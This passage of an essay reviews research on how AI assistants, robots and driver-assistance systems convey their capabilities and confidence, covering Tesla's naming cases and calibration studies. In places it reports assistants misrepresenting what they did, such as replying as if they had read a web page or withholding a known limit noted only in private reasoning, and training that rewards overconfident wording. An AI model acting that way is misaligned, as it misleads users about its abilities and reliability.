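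Asking an assistant what it can do is unreliable. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) read 754 conversations flagged by automated screening and found 450 in which the user seemed to assume an ability that the assistant lacked. The most common was reading web pages, in 221 conversations. Only about a quarter of those contained an explicit correction such as "I cannot". In some, the assistant replied as if it had visited the page. In another conversation, the assistant asked for two files as attachments, then said it couldn't receive files when the user asked how to attach them.

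These conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and the assistant was a version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with no tools. Some users may also have been testing it. O'Brien and colleagues use this evidence to recommend communicating abilities outside the conversation. Their advice still seems sound, because the people who build an interface know which tools they have connected, while the model may only produce a plausible answer.

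A visible list of functions is one way for an assistant to tell users what it can do, but a long list might make the assistant seem better than it is. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* with 270 Reddit users, who saw an AI panel beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. Some panels only summarised the post, while others also tagged its topics and checked its facts. Half of the panels also gave a short rationale.

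Showing three functions made people see the assistant as more versatile (standardised effect 0.40). The effects on perceived intelligence (0.13) and on trust in its ability (0.11), integrity (0.09) and benevolence (0.04) were not significant after correction for multiple tests. The rationale had no reliable effect on any measure. Showing the functions may still have a small effect on trust in ability, since the estimate is compatible with values from about zero to 0.23. But people seem to have taken the display mainly as information about what the assistant does, not how well it does it. That is reassuring for designers who want to list functions, but users would need another way to learn how often the fact-checks are right.

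### At the start or when it matters

The recipe assistant explained itself only after it detected a problem. In *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) compared this timing with an explanation at the start. Participants made three visits to a pretend restaurant, where a robot waiter seated them and took their orders. When problems arose, one version of the robot apologised and carried on, while another explained what it had heard and what it had expected. A third began each part of the visit by describing what it would do. It warned people that it might mishear them, asked them to repeat themselves if it did, and said that it worked best if they kept to the flow of the conversation. The table gives first-visit results for the 113 people included in the analysis.

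| Measure | Apology only | Explained after problems | Explained at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.34 | 3.49 | 3.93 |
| Would use again (1 to 5) | 3.48 | 3.69 | 4.00 |
| Ease of use (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| Trust in performance (1 to 7) | 4.59 | 4.74 | 4.83 |
| Words per utterance | 3.92 | 3.89 | 4.63 |

The robot that explained at the start scored significantly higher on enjoyment and willingness to use it again than the robot that apologised. The robot that explained after problems did not differ significantly from either, so the study doesn't establish that explaining early works better than explaining later. The comparison was also uneven, because only 3 of the 37 people who heard the explanation at the start were completely unfamiliar with social robots, compared with 11 of 40 in the apology group and 13 of 36 in the group that heard it after problems.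 In a sample of ten conversations per version, the robot that explained after problems also had the most misunderstandings.

The study does show a weakness in explaining problems only as they occur, because the robot has to notice them first. When it failed to detect speech, it gave no explanation. People who had heard the warning at the start repeated themselves, often with visible frustration, while those with the apologetic robot tended to wait in confusion. Operator's users were similarly left without an explanation when it froze.

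An agent that explains every problem it notices will also interrupt people needlessly. One customer asked the robot to be quick, and it misheard the end of the sentence as "find 500". It had already understood the request but still asked what "find 500" meant. An agent should probably ignore a misheard phrase if clarifying it wouldn't change what the agent does next.

Explaining an assistant's abilities at the start interrupts everyone, including people who already know them. The robot gave its explanation on every visit, and ratings dropped sharply among people who were extremely familiar with social robots. There were only three such people, so the drop may be due to chance, but repeating the same introduction to regular customers is still hard to justify. The recipe assistant avoids this by giving each tip once, and only to people who seem not to know it.

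An agent can also explain a limit before it causes a problem. In a test case from *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), a user wanted to return some items and cancel another. One agent mentioned that it could only cancel the whole order, so the user skipped the cancellation and went ahead with the return. Another agent noted the relevant details in its private reasoning but didn't tell the user about the restriction, and the user confirmed the cancellation. The best time to explain a limit like this is just before the decision it affects. A general warning about mishearing belongs at the start, because the agent may not notice when it has misheard.

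An agent also has to repeat or correct what it has said about its abilities when they change. Microsoft advises designers to tell users when an AI system adds or updates its capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues note that GPT-4 gained the ability to run Python in 2023, at first only for paying users who switched it on. Whether a request was reasonable could therefore depend on the user's subscription and settings.

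Users can easily miss new abilities, because someone who has learned that an assistant can't do something will stop asking for it, and so never prompt the assistant to explain that it now can. The assistant could mention the new ability when it sees the user doing the work by hand, much as the recipe assistant did with ingredients. If a change creates a risk, the assistant needs to tell users without waiting for such an opportunity. Sanchez and colleagues describe a user who believes that a coding agent can't read the files listed in a project's .gitignore, and so may unknowingly send sensitive data to another company. If an update gives an agent access to files it couldn't read before, its users need to know before they next open a project.

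## Driver-assistance names, warnings and smooth driving

A driver who misjudges what her car can do can be killed. Many new cars have what the engineering body SAE International classes as Level 2 driver assistance. A Level 2 system keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed and its distance from the car ahead, but the driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The system monitors the road itself only from Level 3 upwards, and at Level 3 the driver must still take over when the system prompts her to.

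Drivers form their expectations of a driver-assistance system from its name, its warnings and their experience of driving with it. The name is a statement of capability that they see before buying the car and again whenever they switch the system on. The manual, the website and the car itself warn them that they have to supervise. But driving without trouble, perhaps for thousands of kilometres, is an implicit cue that supervision is unnecessary.

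### What people infer from a name

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, tested how much drivers infer from a driver-assistance system's name alone. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, describes a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers in 2018. Each driver heard two of five names, chosen at random, so about 800 people judged each name. Interviewers didn't say who made the systems or what they did, and few of the drivers had ever driven a car with one.

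IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with a system called "Autopilot", Tesla's name, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. "Autopilot" also had the highest share who thought it would be safe to read, text, phone or look at the scenery. Six percent thought they could safely take a nap, compared with 3% for the other names. With groups of this size, the 15-point gap on hands-off driving is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, some respondents may have recognised the name from the news and judged Tesla's reputation as well as the word.

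The other names also misled people. Nissan's "ProPILOT Assist" requires hands on the wheel, yet a third of respondents thought they could let go, even with "Assist" in the name. Cadillac's "Super Cruise" lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, provided they watch the road. According to InsideEVs' *IIHS*, a news report on the survey, 27% of respondents thought this was safe.

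### The California case

In July 2022, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising. California DMV's *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Tesla Inc* (2022) lists statements that appeared mainly on Tesla's website, on at least five dates between May 2021 and July 2022. Two were the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Another described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In the last, Tesla told owners that they only had to get in, tell the car where to go and step out at the entrance, and the car would then park itself.

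The accusation also dealt with Tesla's disclaimer that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". The DMV argued that this contradicted the other statements and so "does not cure the violation". (Its later press releases date the accusations to November 2023, apparently because it had amended them.)

Administrative Law Judge Juliet Cox declined to dismiss the case in June 2024. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, she issued a proposed decision on 20 November that treated the two names differently. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes her reasoning that "Autopilot" was not "unambiguously false". Tesla had long maintained that the word refers to aircraft systems, which still need a pilot. But Cox held that Tesla was using the ambiguity to mislead people while keeping some deniability, since a reasonable person could believe that a car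 on Autopilot doesn't need a driver's constant attention.

Cox found the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The Daily Dot quotes her view that a reasonable consumer "likely would believe" that a car with this feature could travel safely without constant human attention. Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally. Cox also pointed out that the sentence about "no action required" was in the present tense, although Tesla had described it as a statement of future intent.

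Cox had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV adopted her findings on 16 December 2025 but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

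On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Four days earlier, Tesla had sued to overturn the finding, arguing that the department never proved that consumers were confused (Electrek, *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*).

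### A new name in Europe and a setback for buyers

Tesla went further in Europe, where it needed regulators' approval. In early October 2026, it began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, while the American site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Germany's transport ministry had called the old name misleading because the system doesn't do all of the driving. Tesla offered the new name during talks in September, and Germany agreed to support approval across the EU.

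Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, found that Tesla's German sales page was a translation of the American one with a different product name. Tesla still promised to drive people "almost anywhere" under their supervision, and ended the page with a section headed "The future is autonomous". A buyer who reads the whole page could have much the same expectations as before the name change.

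American buyers were suing over a different claim by Tesla, that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving. They said it had persuaded them to pay extra for software that didn't work. In 2025, District Judge Rita Lin let thousands of Californians sue together as a class. According to *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025), she compared Tesla's website to a product label that buyers are very likely to see while making a purchase. She limited the class to the period when the statement was on the site.

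The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed this on 16 October 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), the plaintiffs couldn't show that every class member had been exposed to the statement, so the case raised too many individual questions about what each buyer saw. The court did not decide whether the statement was false. The drivers have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

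The DMV had to show that the advertising was likely to mislead a reasonable person, while the buyers, in their own case, had to show who had seen it. A false statement on a website can't change the expectations of someone who never reads it, but owners can hardly avoid seeing a product's name.

### Whether the warnings cured the name

Tesla's main defence was that it had always told people to supervise. In its trial brief, as summarised in The Star's opinion column *Has Musk lied about self-driving Teslas?* (2025), Tesla argued that warnings had always qualified both names. It also argued that the disputed descriptions came from an "aspirational" page for recruiting engineers, not from advertising aimed at buyers. At the June 2024 hearing, Tesla's lawyers added that "capability" meant what the cars would be able to do after future software updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must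 Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024).

The telephone survey can't show whether the warnings worked, because its respondents heard only the names. Owners are a better test because they have the manual and get warnings in the car. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) surveyed about 600 regular users, roughly 200 for each of three systems. The table shows their answers next to those from the telephone survey. The questions were different, so answers can be compared only within a column.

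| System | Thought hands-off driving safe, from the name alone | Regular users comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 48% | 42% |
| ProPILOT Assist | 33% | 12% |
| Super Cruise | 27% | 53% |

The 42% figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that warnings corrected the impression the name gave. These drivers used Autopilot routinely, and a large minority were comfortable treating it as something its manual said it was not. Fatal crashes suggest the same problem, though we can't know what those drivers believed. When a Tesla went under a lorry's trailer in Florida in March 2019, Autopilot was on and the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel.

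But the table also suggests that the name doesn't explain all of this. The name Super Cruise had the most modest effect in the telephone survey, yet its users were the most complacent. The system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and its television adverts showed them clapping along to a song. Once people own the car, what the system lets them do and how the company advertises it may matter more than its name. Owners of the different systems also differed in age and sex, and people who want to do other things at the wheel may choose a hands-free system. A study that gave the same system different names would provide better evidence.

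Tesla's argument that nobody was confused is weaker. After the decision, it complained that "not one single customer came forward" (quoted in *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules*). Cox had already written that the DMV doesn't need evidence that an advert deceived anyone, and a driver who wrongly thinks she can look away has no reason to complain until something goes wrong. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, reports that Tesla's own poll for the case found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. If so, that is too many for a safety instruction, even if it may be acceptable for an advert.

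The defence based on future software helps explain the name but is a weak justification for it, because someone deciding whether to watch the road needs to know what the car can do today. Putting the warning in the name, as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" does, at least ensures that people who see the claim also see the qualification. This probably helps, but a third of respondents said they would let go of the wheel under "ProPILOT Assist", which suggests that one cautious word won't correct everyone's expectations.

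### Displays that show what the system is doing

A warning to supervise at all times is true but doesn't tell the driver when she is most likely to be needed. In the terms used earlier for confidence scores, it has no discrimination. A display inside the car could do better by showing how reliable the automation is at that moment, or at least whether it is working. (The lights on the outside of automated cars do a similar job for pedestrians.)

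Many cars have a simple status display. In the 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class, a steering-wheel icon on the dashboard is green while the car is steering itself and grey when road conditions have made the function inactive, sometimes with a brief flash of yellow in between. A car icon is green when the system has detected a vehicle ahead and grey when it has not. The icons don't estimate the system's chance of failing, but a driver who understood them would know when to steer and when to be ready to brake.

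IIHS researchers showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from the driver's seat of this car and asked them what the two functions were doing and, if one was inactive, why. Half had received a short introduction to the icons. Almost everyone could tell when the car had adjusted its speed or detected a vehicle ahead. Most people in both groups struggled when the system had not detected the vehicle ahead because that vehicle was still out of range. Most of those without the introduction also had trouble telling when the steering was inactive. Many of those with the introduction could tell, but often couldn't explain why it was inactive.

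So people understood the display best when the automation was working and worst when they might have to act. Part of the problem is that the display signals a lapse in the automation by removing something, such as an icon's colour or the picture of a car. Pedestrians similarly struggle to tell what an unlit display means. An audible alert would be harder to miss, although drivers often find such alerts annoying.

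The experiment measured understanding, so it can't show whether a clearer display would make drivers take over sooner or watch the road more. A clearer display might even make drivers watch the road less, because those who trust the icon to turn grey in time have less reason to look. That would be safe only if the system reliably detected its own failures. When sensors miss a trailer across the road, a display that relies on them will probably show a clear road too.

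### Thousands of kilometres without trouble

Smooth driving competes with all of these messages, and a driver gets more of it every day. Suppose that a system would crash once every 50,000 km on average if nobody supervised it, and that its failures are scattered at random. The chance of covering a distance $d$ (in kilometres) without meeting one of these failures is

$$e^{-d/50{,}000}$$

A driver who uses the system for 15,000 km a year has a 74% chance of going her first year without a failure that would cause a crash if she weren't supervising, and a 41% chance of going three years without one. If she stopped supervising, she would crash about once every three years and four months.

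A trouble-free year is also weaker evidence than it feels. Even if the system failed on average once every 5,000 km, or three times a year, about one driver in twenty would get through the year without seeing a failure. So her car could still be far too dangerous to leave unsupervised. In the experiments on wrong descriptions, people who were told the automation was 90% reliable corrected that belief after a day's use, but that automation failed a quarter of the time. A driver whose car failed that often would learn just as fast, though she might not survive the failures. As failures become rarer, supervising becomes duller and experience corrects a misleading name more slowly.

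A driver might seldom see a serious failure. In October 2025, the American road safety regulator opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas after linking 58 incidents to Full Self-Driving, Electrek reports. That is about one known incident for every 50,000 cars, so the great majority of owners will not have experienced one. The figure isn't a failure rate, because many of those cars may never have used the system, and drivers presumably prevented or didn't report many other failures.

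The driver's own interventions also make it harder for her to judge the system. If she brakes in time when the system doesn't, the journey still ends safely, and she may remember it as a good one. Many of the regular users in the IIHS survey said they had had to take over suddenly because the automation did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they shouldn't have been. They also reported eating or texting more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. The survey didn't measure their behavior before they started using their systems, so it can't separate the effect of smooth driving from habits they already had.

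Some cars use sensors in the steering wheel or a camera facing the driver to check whether she is paying attention, and remind her if she isn't. Autopilot and Super Cruise can also lock drivers out by switching off and not letting them restart the system. About 40% of their users said that the system had switched off and would not reactivate, though some were confusing a lockout with a temporary suspension. Most users who had received reminders found them helpful and felt safer with them. A lockout can work even on a driver who believes that the car can drive itself, because it takes away the automation she was relying on.

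## Chatbots that put their confidence into words

ChatGPT carries a standing notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The notice is true but doesn't identify which answers users should check. A chatbot can be more specific by stating some answers plainly and beginning others with what linguists call a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but".

Whether a hedge helps depends on the internal probability that the model gives its answer, the confidence its wording expresses, and the confidence a reader takes from it. These can differ widely. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustration in which a model picks answer C to a multiple-choice question with an internal probability of 46%. A reader who sees the model's explanation thinks C is 95% likely to be right, but the correct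 answer is A.

The internal probability comes from how a language model generates text, which is by computing a probability for every possible next piece. If a question has four options, researchers can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. For an open question, they can ask the model whether its answer is true and read off the probability of "true", or ask the same question many times and count how often the answer recurs. Chatbot users normally don't see these probabilities or counts.

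### From internal probability to words

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, measured what happens to confidence at each step in seven languages. They gave 23 small and medium-sized open models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language. For each answer, they recorded the model's internal probability, how often the model repeated the answer in ten attempts, and the confidence it stated when asked for a percentage and when asked for words. They converted the worded hedges into probabilities based on native speakers' judgements.

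The internal probability was the best calibrated of the four measures, followed by repeated attempts, hedges and then stated percentages. Models favoured round figures such as 25%, 50% and 75%. Their expressed confidence sometimes fell below 25%, although a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Calibration was best in English, but the difference between English and French was not statistically significant.

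Asking models for a hedge also seems to have made their internal probabilities less well calibrated, so some information is lost before they choose their words. The expected calibration error of these probabilities was 0.11 when models simply answered and 0.28 when they had to add a hedge.

The internal probability was no longer better calibrated than the hedges when the researchers removed the answer options and let some of the models reply freely. The average probability of the words in an answer had a calibration error of 0.54, compared with 0.49 for hedges, and both are very poor. In free text, a word's probability depends on how natural the phrasing is as well as on whether the answer is true.

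A model might still use hedges in a consistent way of its own. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% sure, its users could learn what "perhaps" meant. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Liu and Cohan estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and calculating the share that didn't contradict the sentence. They defined a hedge's meaning for a model as the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained the hedge.

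These averages differed from GPT-5's confidence by a mean of 0.11 on new questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges all meant much the same thing. The standard deviation of their meanings was only about 8% of the average, so a user would have learned little from which hedge it chose.

For most models, the expressions ranked in a similar order from one question set to another. However, Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the expressions, and much of the agreement came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When they left out the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Users of these models can therefore learn something from whether an answer has a hedge, but not much from whether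 the hedge is "likely" or "possibly".

### From words to the reader

How readers interpret a chatbot's words adds further uncertainty. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of several languages for the lowest and highest probability that an AI's phrasing seemed to give its answer. English speakers' average range was 39% to 61%, and some people's ranges for the same phrase didn't overlap at all. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest expressions than speakers of the other languages did, while Japanese speakers read less into the strongest ones.

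A reader has to decide from this vague impression whether to use the answer or check it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer, depending on the phrase it began with. The table shows some of these phrases.

| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
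| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, chance could easily explain the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", though not the gap between "not sure" and "sure".

*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges also help people get the right answer. In the experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. The effects of the two kinds of hedge may not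 differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't establish that the first person works better.

Reliance also varies by language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, first had three models answer the same 7,494 questions in five languages and express their confidence in each answer. When GPT-4o used strong wording such as "I'm 100% sure", it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. It got about 19% of all the English questions wrong, so its English answers were more likely to be right when it sounded sure. Llama-3.1-70B was wrong 36% of the time when it sounded sure in English and 33% overall, so its strong wording was no sign of a more accurate answer.

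For each of three languages, the researchers then recruited 45 people who spoke both that language and English. Participants saw a hard geography question and the beginning of an AI's answer, then chose to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. Multiplying these figures by GPT-4o's error rates gives a chance of about 7% in English and 12% in Japanese that a strongly worded answer would be wrong and the reader would rely on it anyway.

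These results seem to conflict with the finding that Japanese speakers take strong expressions to mean less confidence, perhaps because the two studies measured different things. A reader can notice that a model sounds less than certain and still decide that its answer is good enough to rely on. The participants also differed, since only the reliance study required them to be fluent in English as well.

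### What models know and what people think they know

In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers and colleagues compared the probabilities that language models internally assigned to their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team works, describes the study as some of the first research on how language models communicate uncertainty. In the main experiments, 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini (which the paper mostly calls GPT-4o) answered trivia questions.

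In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' normal explanations. In the second, 179 people saw explanations that described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". The researchers used the second experiment to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal probability. The table shows the calibration error (lower is better) and the AUC (higher is better, and 0.5 is chance).

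| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model's internal probability | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error: readers, normal explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error: readers, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUC: model's internal probability | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC: readers, normal explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
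| AUC: readers, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With normal explanations, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities separated them fairly well. By a rough measure, the readers' AUC was only 33% to 41% as far above chance as the models' AUC. Matching the wording to the models' confidence raised this to between 62% and 77%.

The readers' overconfidence may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers chose questions to cover every level of internal probability, so the models made more mistakes than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger set of trivia questions right, but only 63% of those that participants saw. A reader who expected about 85% would have been overconfident in the experiment but well calibrated on ordinary trivia. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at picking out the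 wrong answers.

Participants in the study saw all three levels of wording whatever the model's internal probability was, and the researchers afterwards kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the probability. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match for probabilities up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that. They chose these thresholds to get good results on the same data, which makes the figures in the table look better than they should. But the average over all the thresholds they tried was still better than the result for normal explanations, with a calibration error of 0.20 and an AUC of 0.65. A chatbot whose wording consistently matched its probability, which nobody in the study used, might do better still because its users could learn to trust its hedges.

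Although matched wording improved participants' judgements, it didn't improve their accuracy when they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, because few of them knew enough to correct the model. Across those experiments, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A hedge is most useful to people who can look the answer up or ask somebody who knows.

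Hedged wording can also introduce mistakes. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and it correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When told to explain why it wasn't sure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together.

### Length and plain statements as cues

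The second experiment also varied how long the explanations were. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third kind of response gave only the answer and the level of confidence, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still in those with long ones. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

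So readers responded both to the explicit hedge and to length, an implicit cue. A developer can tie the hedge to the model's internal probability, but the extra words in this experiment gave readers no information about whether the answer was right. A long, detailed explanation may even partly cancel the effect of the hedge that introduces it, so a chatbot that is unsure should probably keep its explanation short.

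People also take the lack of a hedge as a cue. The bilingual participants relied on plain openings such as "The answer is..." even more than on strong expressions of certainty. This makes sense, since people seldom say they are sure of something unless there is some doubt about it. Models rarely express confidence in words unless someone prompts them to, so people rely most on the style that models ordinarily use.

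There is less direct evidence here about fluency and tone. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations separately from their wording, but their "sure" and "not sure" explanations also gave different reasons, so readers may have reacted to the reasons as well as the tone.

### Percentages in place of words

A number is less vague than "probably". *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, asked 11 models for the probability that their answers were right. The models, from 2024 and 2025, included o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

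The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so a user couldn't correct their stated confidence by subtracting nine points from every figure. To show this, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables supplied the correct probabilities. On average, the models stated a 34% chance of being within one year, when the true figure was 10%, and an 81% chance of being within 20 years, when it was 92%.

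People show the same pattern, and the researchers think this is because confidence is a noisy signal that changes too little as questions get harder. Overconfidence is then greatest on the hard questions that people most need help with.

The models that reason at length before answering did much better. On the life-expectancy questions, their stated confidence averaged 53.5% against a true figure of 54.2%, while the other models stated 66.5% against 52.8%. They also rounded less, giving a multiple of 5% in 61% of cases compared with 91% for the others. Stated percentages may therefore be more useful now than in the study of small and medium-sized open models, at least for single questions. (Forecasting success on a whole programming task is harder.)

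### Why training can favour confident wording

Developers often train chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer, then rewarding the model for answers like the preferred ones. Suppose these people can't check the facts and choose the more confident version of an answer 60% of the time. The model then earns more reward for "It's 1847" than for "It's probably 1847", even when the date is wrong. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may also be why chatbots give long explanations, because people tend to prefer detail.

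They offer this only as a hypothesis, along with another that doesn't depend on human preferences. A model writes each word to fit what it has already written, so once it has given an answer, the text most likely to follow is an argument for that answer.

The evidence on training is mixed. Terranova and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The training made internal probabilities better at separating right answers from wrong ones but worse calibrated. It made stated percentages and hedges better calibrated, probably in part because the trained models correctly interpreted what the researchers were asking for.

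### Rewriting an answer to match its chance of being right

After a model has answered, developers can also correct the words it used to express its confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this. The method works with several measures of confidence, and the one based on repeated answers gave the best results.

First, the model answers the same question 20 times, and another model groups the answers by meaning. The method keeps an answer from the largest group. If that group contains 16 of the 20 answers, the raw confidence $\mu$ is 80%.

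The second step corrects for the model's usual overconfidence, using questions whose answers are known. It converts $\mu$ into a new probability $\mu'$ with the formula

$$\mu' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + b)}}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the values that best fit the record of right and wrong answers. With invented values of 0.5 for $w$ and −0.3 for $b$, a raw confidence of 80% becomes about 60%.

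Third, the method searches a list of hedges for the five that readers would take to mean about 60%. The list stores each hedge as a Beta distribution instead of a single number, so the search can also account for how much readers disagree about a phrase. Finally, a language model rewrites the answer using those hedges, with instructions to keep its meaning.

Across three sets of questions, this rewriting cut the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on average. On academic multiple-choice questions, simply telling models to hedge when they were uncertain barely changed the error for four of the five models, but reduced Gemma 4's from 0.28 to 0.15. Rewriting reduced Gemma 4's to 0.08.

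Three small language models stood in for human readers in these tests. Their ratings of hedges correlated at about 0.85 with people's, but the study can't show that people would rely on the rewritten answers more appropriately. Generating 20 answers to every question also takes a lot of computation.

### If a chatbot hedges everything

One objection to hedging is that a cautious chatbot will hedge every answer, and users learn nothing from a hedge that is always there. The objection is right that such a hedge doesn't help users choose which answers to check. Suppose a chatbot gets 70 of 100 answers right. If it hedges all 100, a user must check every answer or risk relying on a wrong one. If it hedges 20 of the 30 wrong answers and 10 of the 70 right ones, she can check those 30 and catch two thirds of the mistakes. The answers without a hedge are then right 86% of the time, and those with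 one 33%.

When hedges are common, people may take them less seriously as signs of doubt. Japanese speakers routinely hedge more, and GPT-4o used weak wording in 59% of its Japanese answers. Rathi and colleagues found that the same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, as one would expect if they had learned to treat hedges as politeness.

The objection supports hedging selectively, which requires a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. On academic questions, Yeh and colleagues found that the models' original wording had an AUC of 0.51, barely better than chance. Telling models to hedge raised it to 0.57, and rewriting based on repeated answers raised it to 0.64. The repeated answers themselves had an AUC of 0.65, so the rewritten wording conveyed almost all the information in them, and further gains would require a better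 signal.

### What developers ask of their models

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, addressed this trade-off by ranking outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The spec's rule of thumb was that a model should mention uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does.

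The ranking discourages constant hedging because a hedge makes a right answer less valuable. How often a model should hedge depends on how far apart the values of the outcomes are. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points if stated plainly and 7 if hedged, declining to answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer is worth −5 if hedged and −20 if stated plainly. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, stating it plainly is worth $30p - 20$ on average, and hedging it is worth $12p - 5$. The model should then decline to answer when $p$ is below 42%, hedge between 42% and 83%, and answer plainly above that. In medicine, where a confident mistake could warrant a penalty much larger than 20 points, the upper threshold would be higher.

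Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning. It also says that Claude should volunteer information about its motives to the people and companies it works for, and tell them how it expects to behave. OpenAI's document said that a model must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda.

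Outsiders can check whether a model meets the calibration requirement by comparing its wording with an answer key. GPT-5's shifting hedges suggest that OpenAI had not fully met its own standard. There is no answer key for a model's motives, so users mostly have to judge those by comparing what the model says it will do with what it does.

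## Coding agents that forecast their own success

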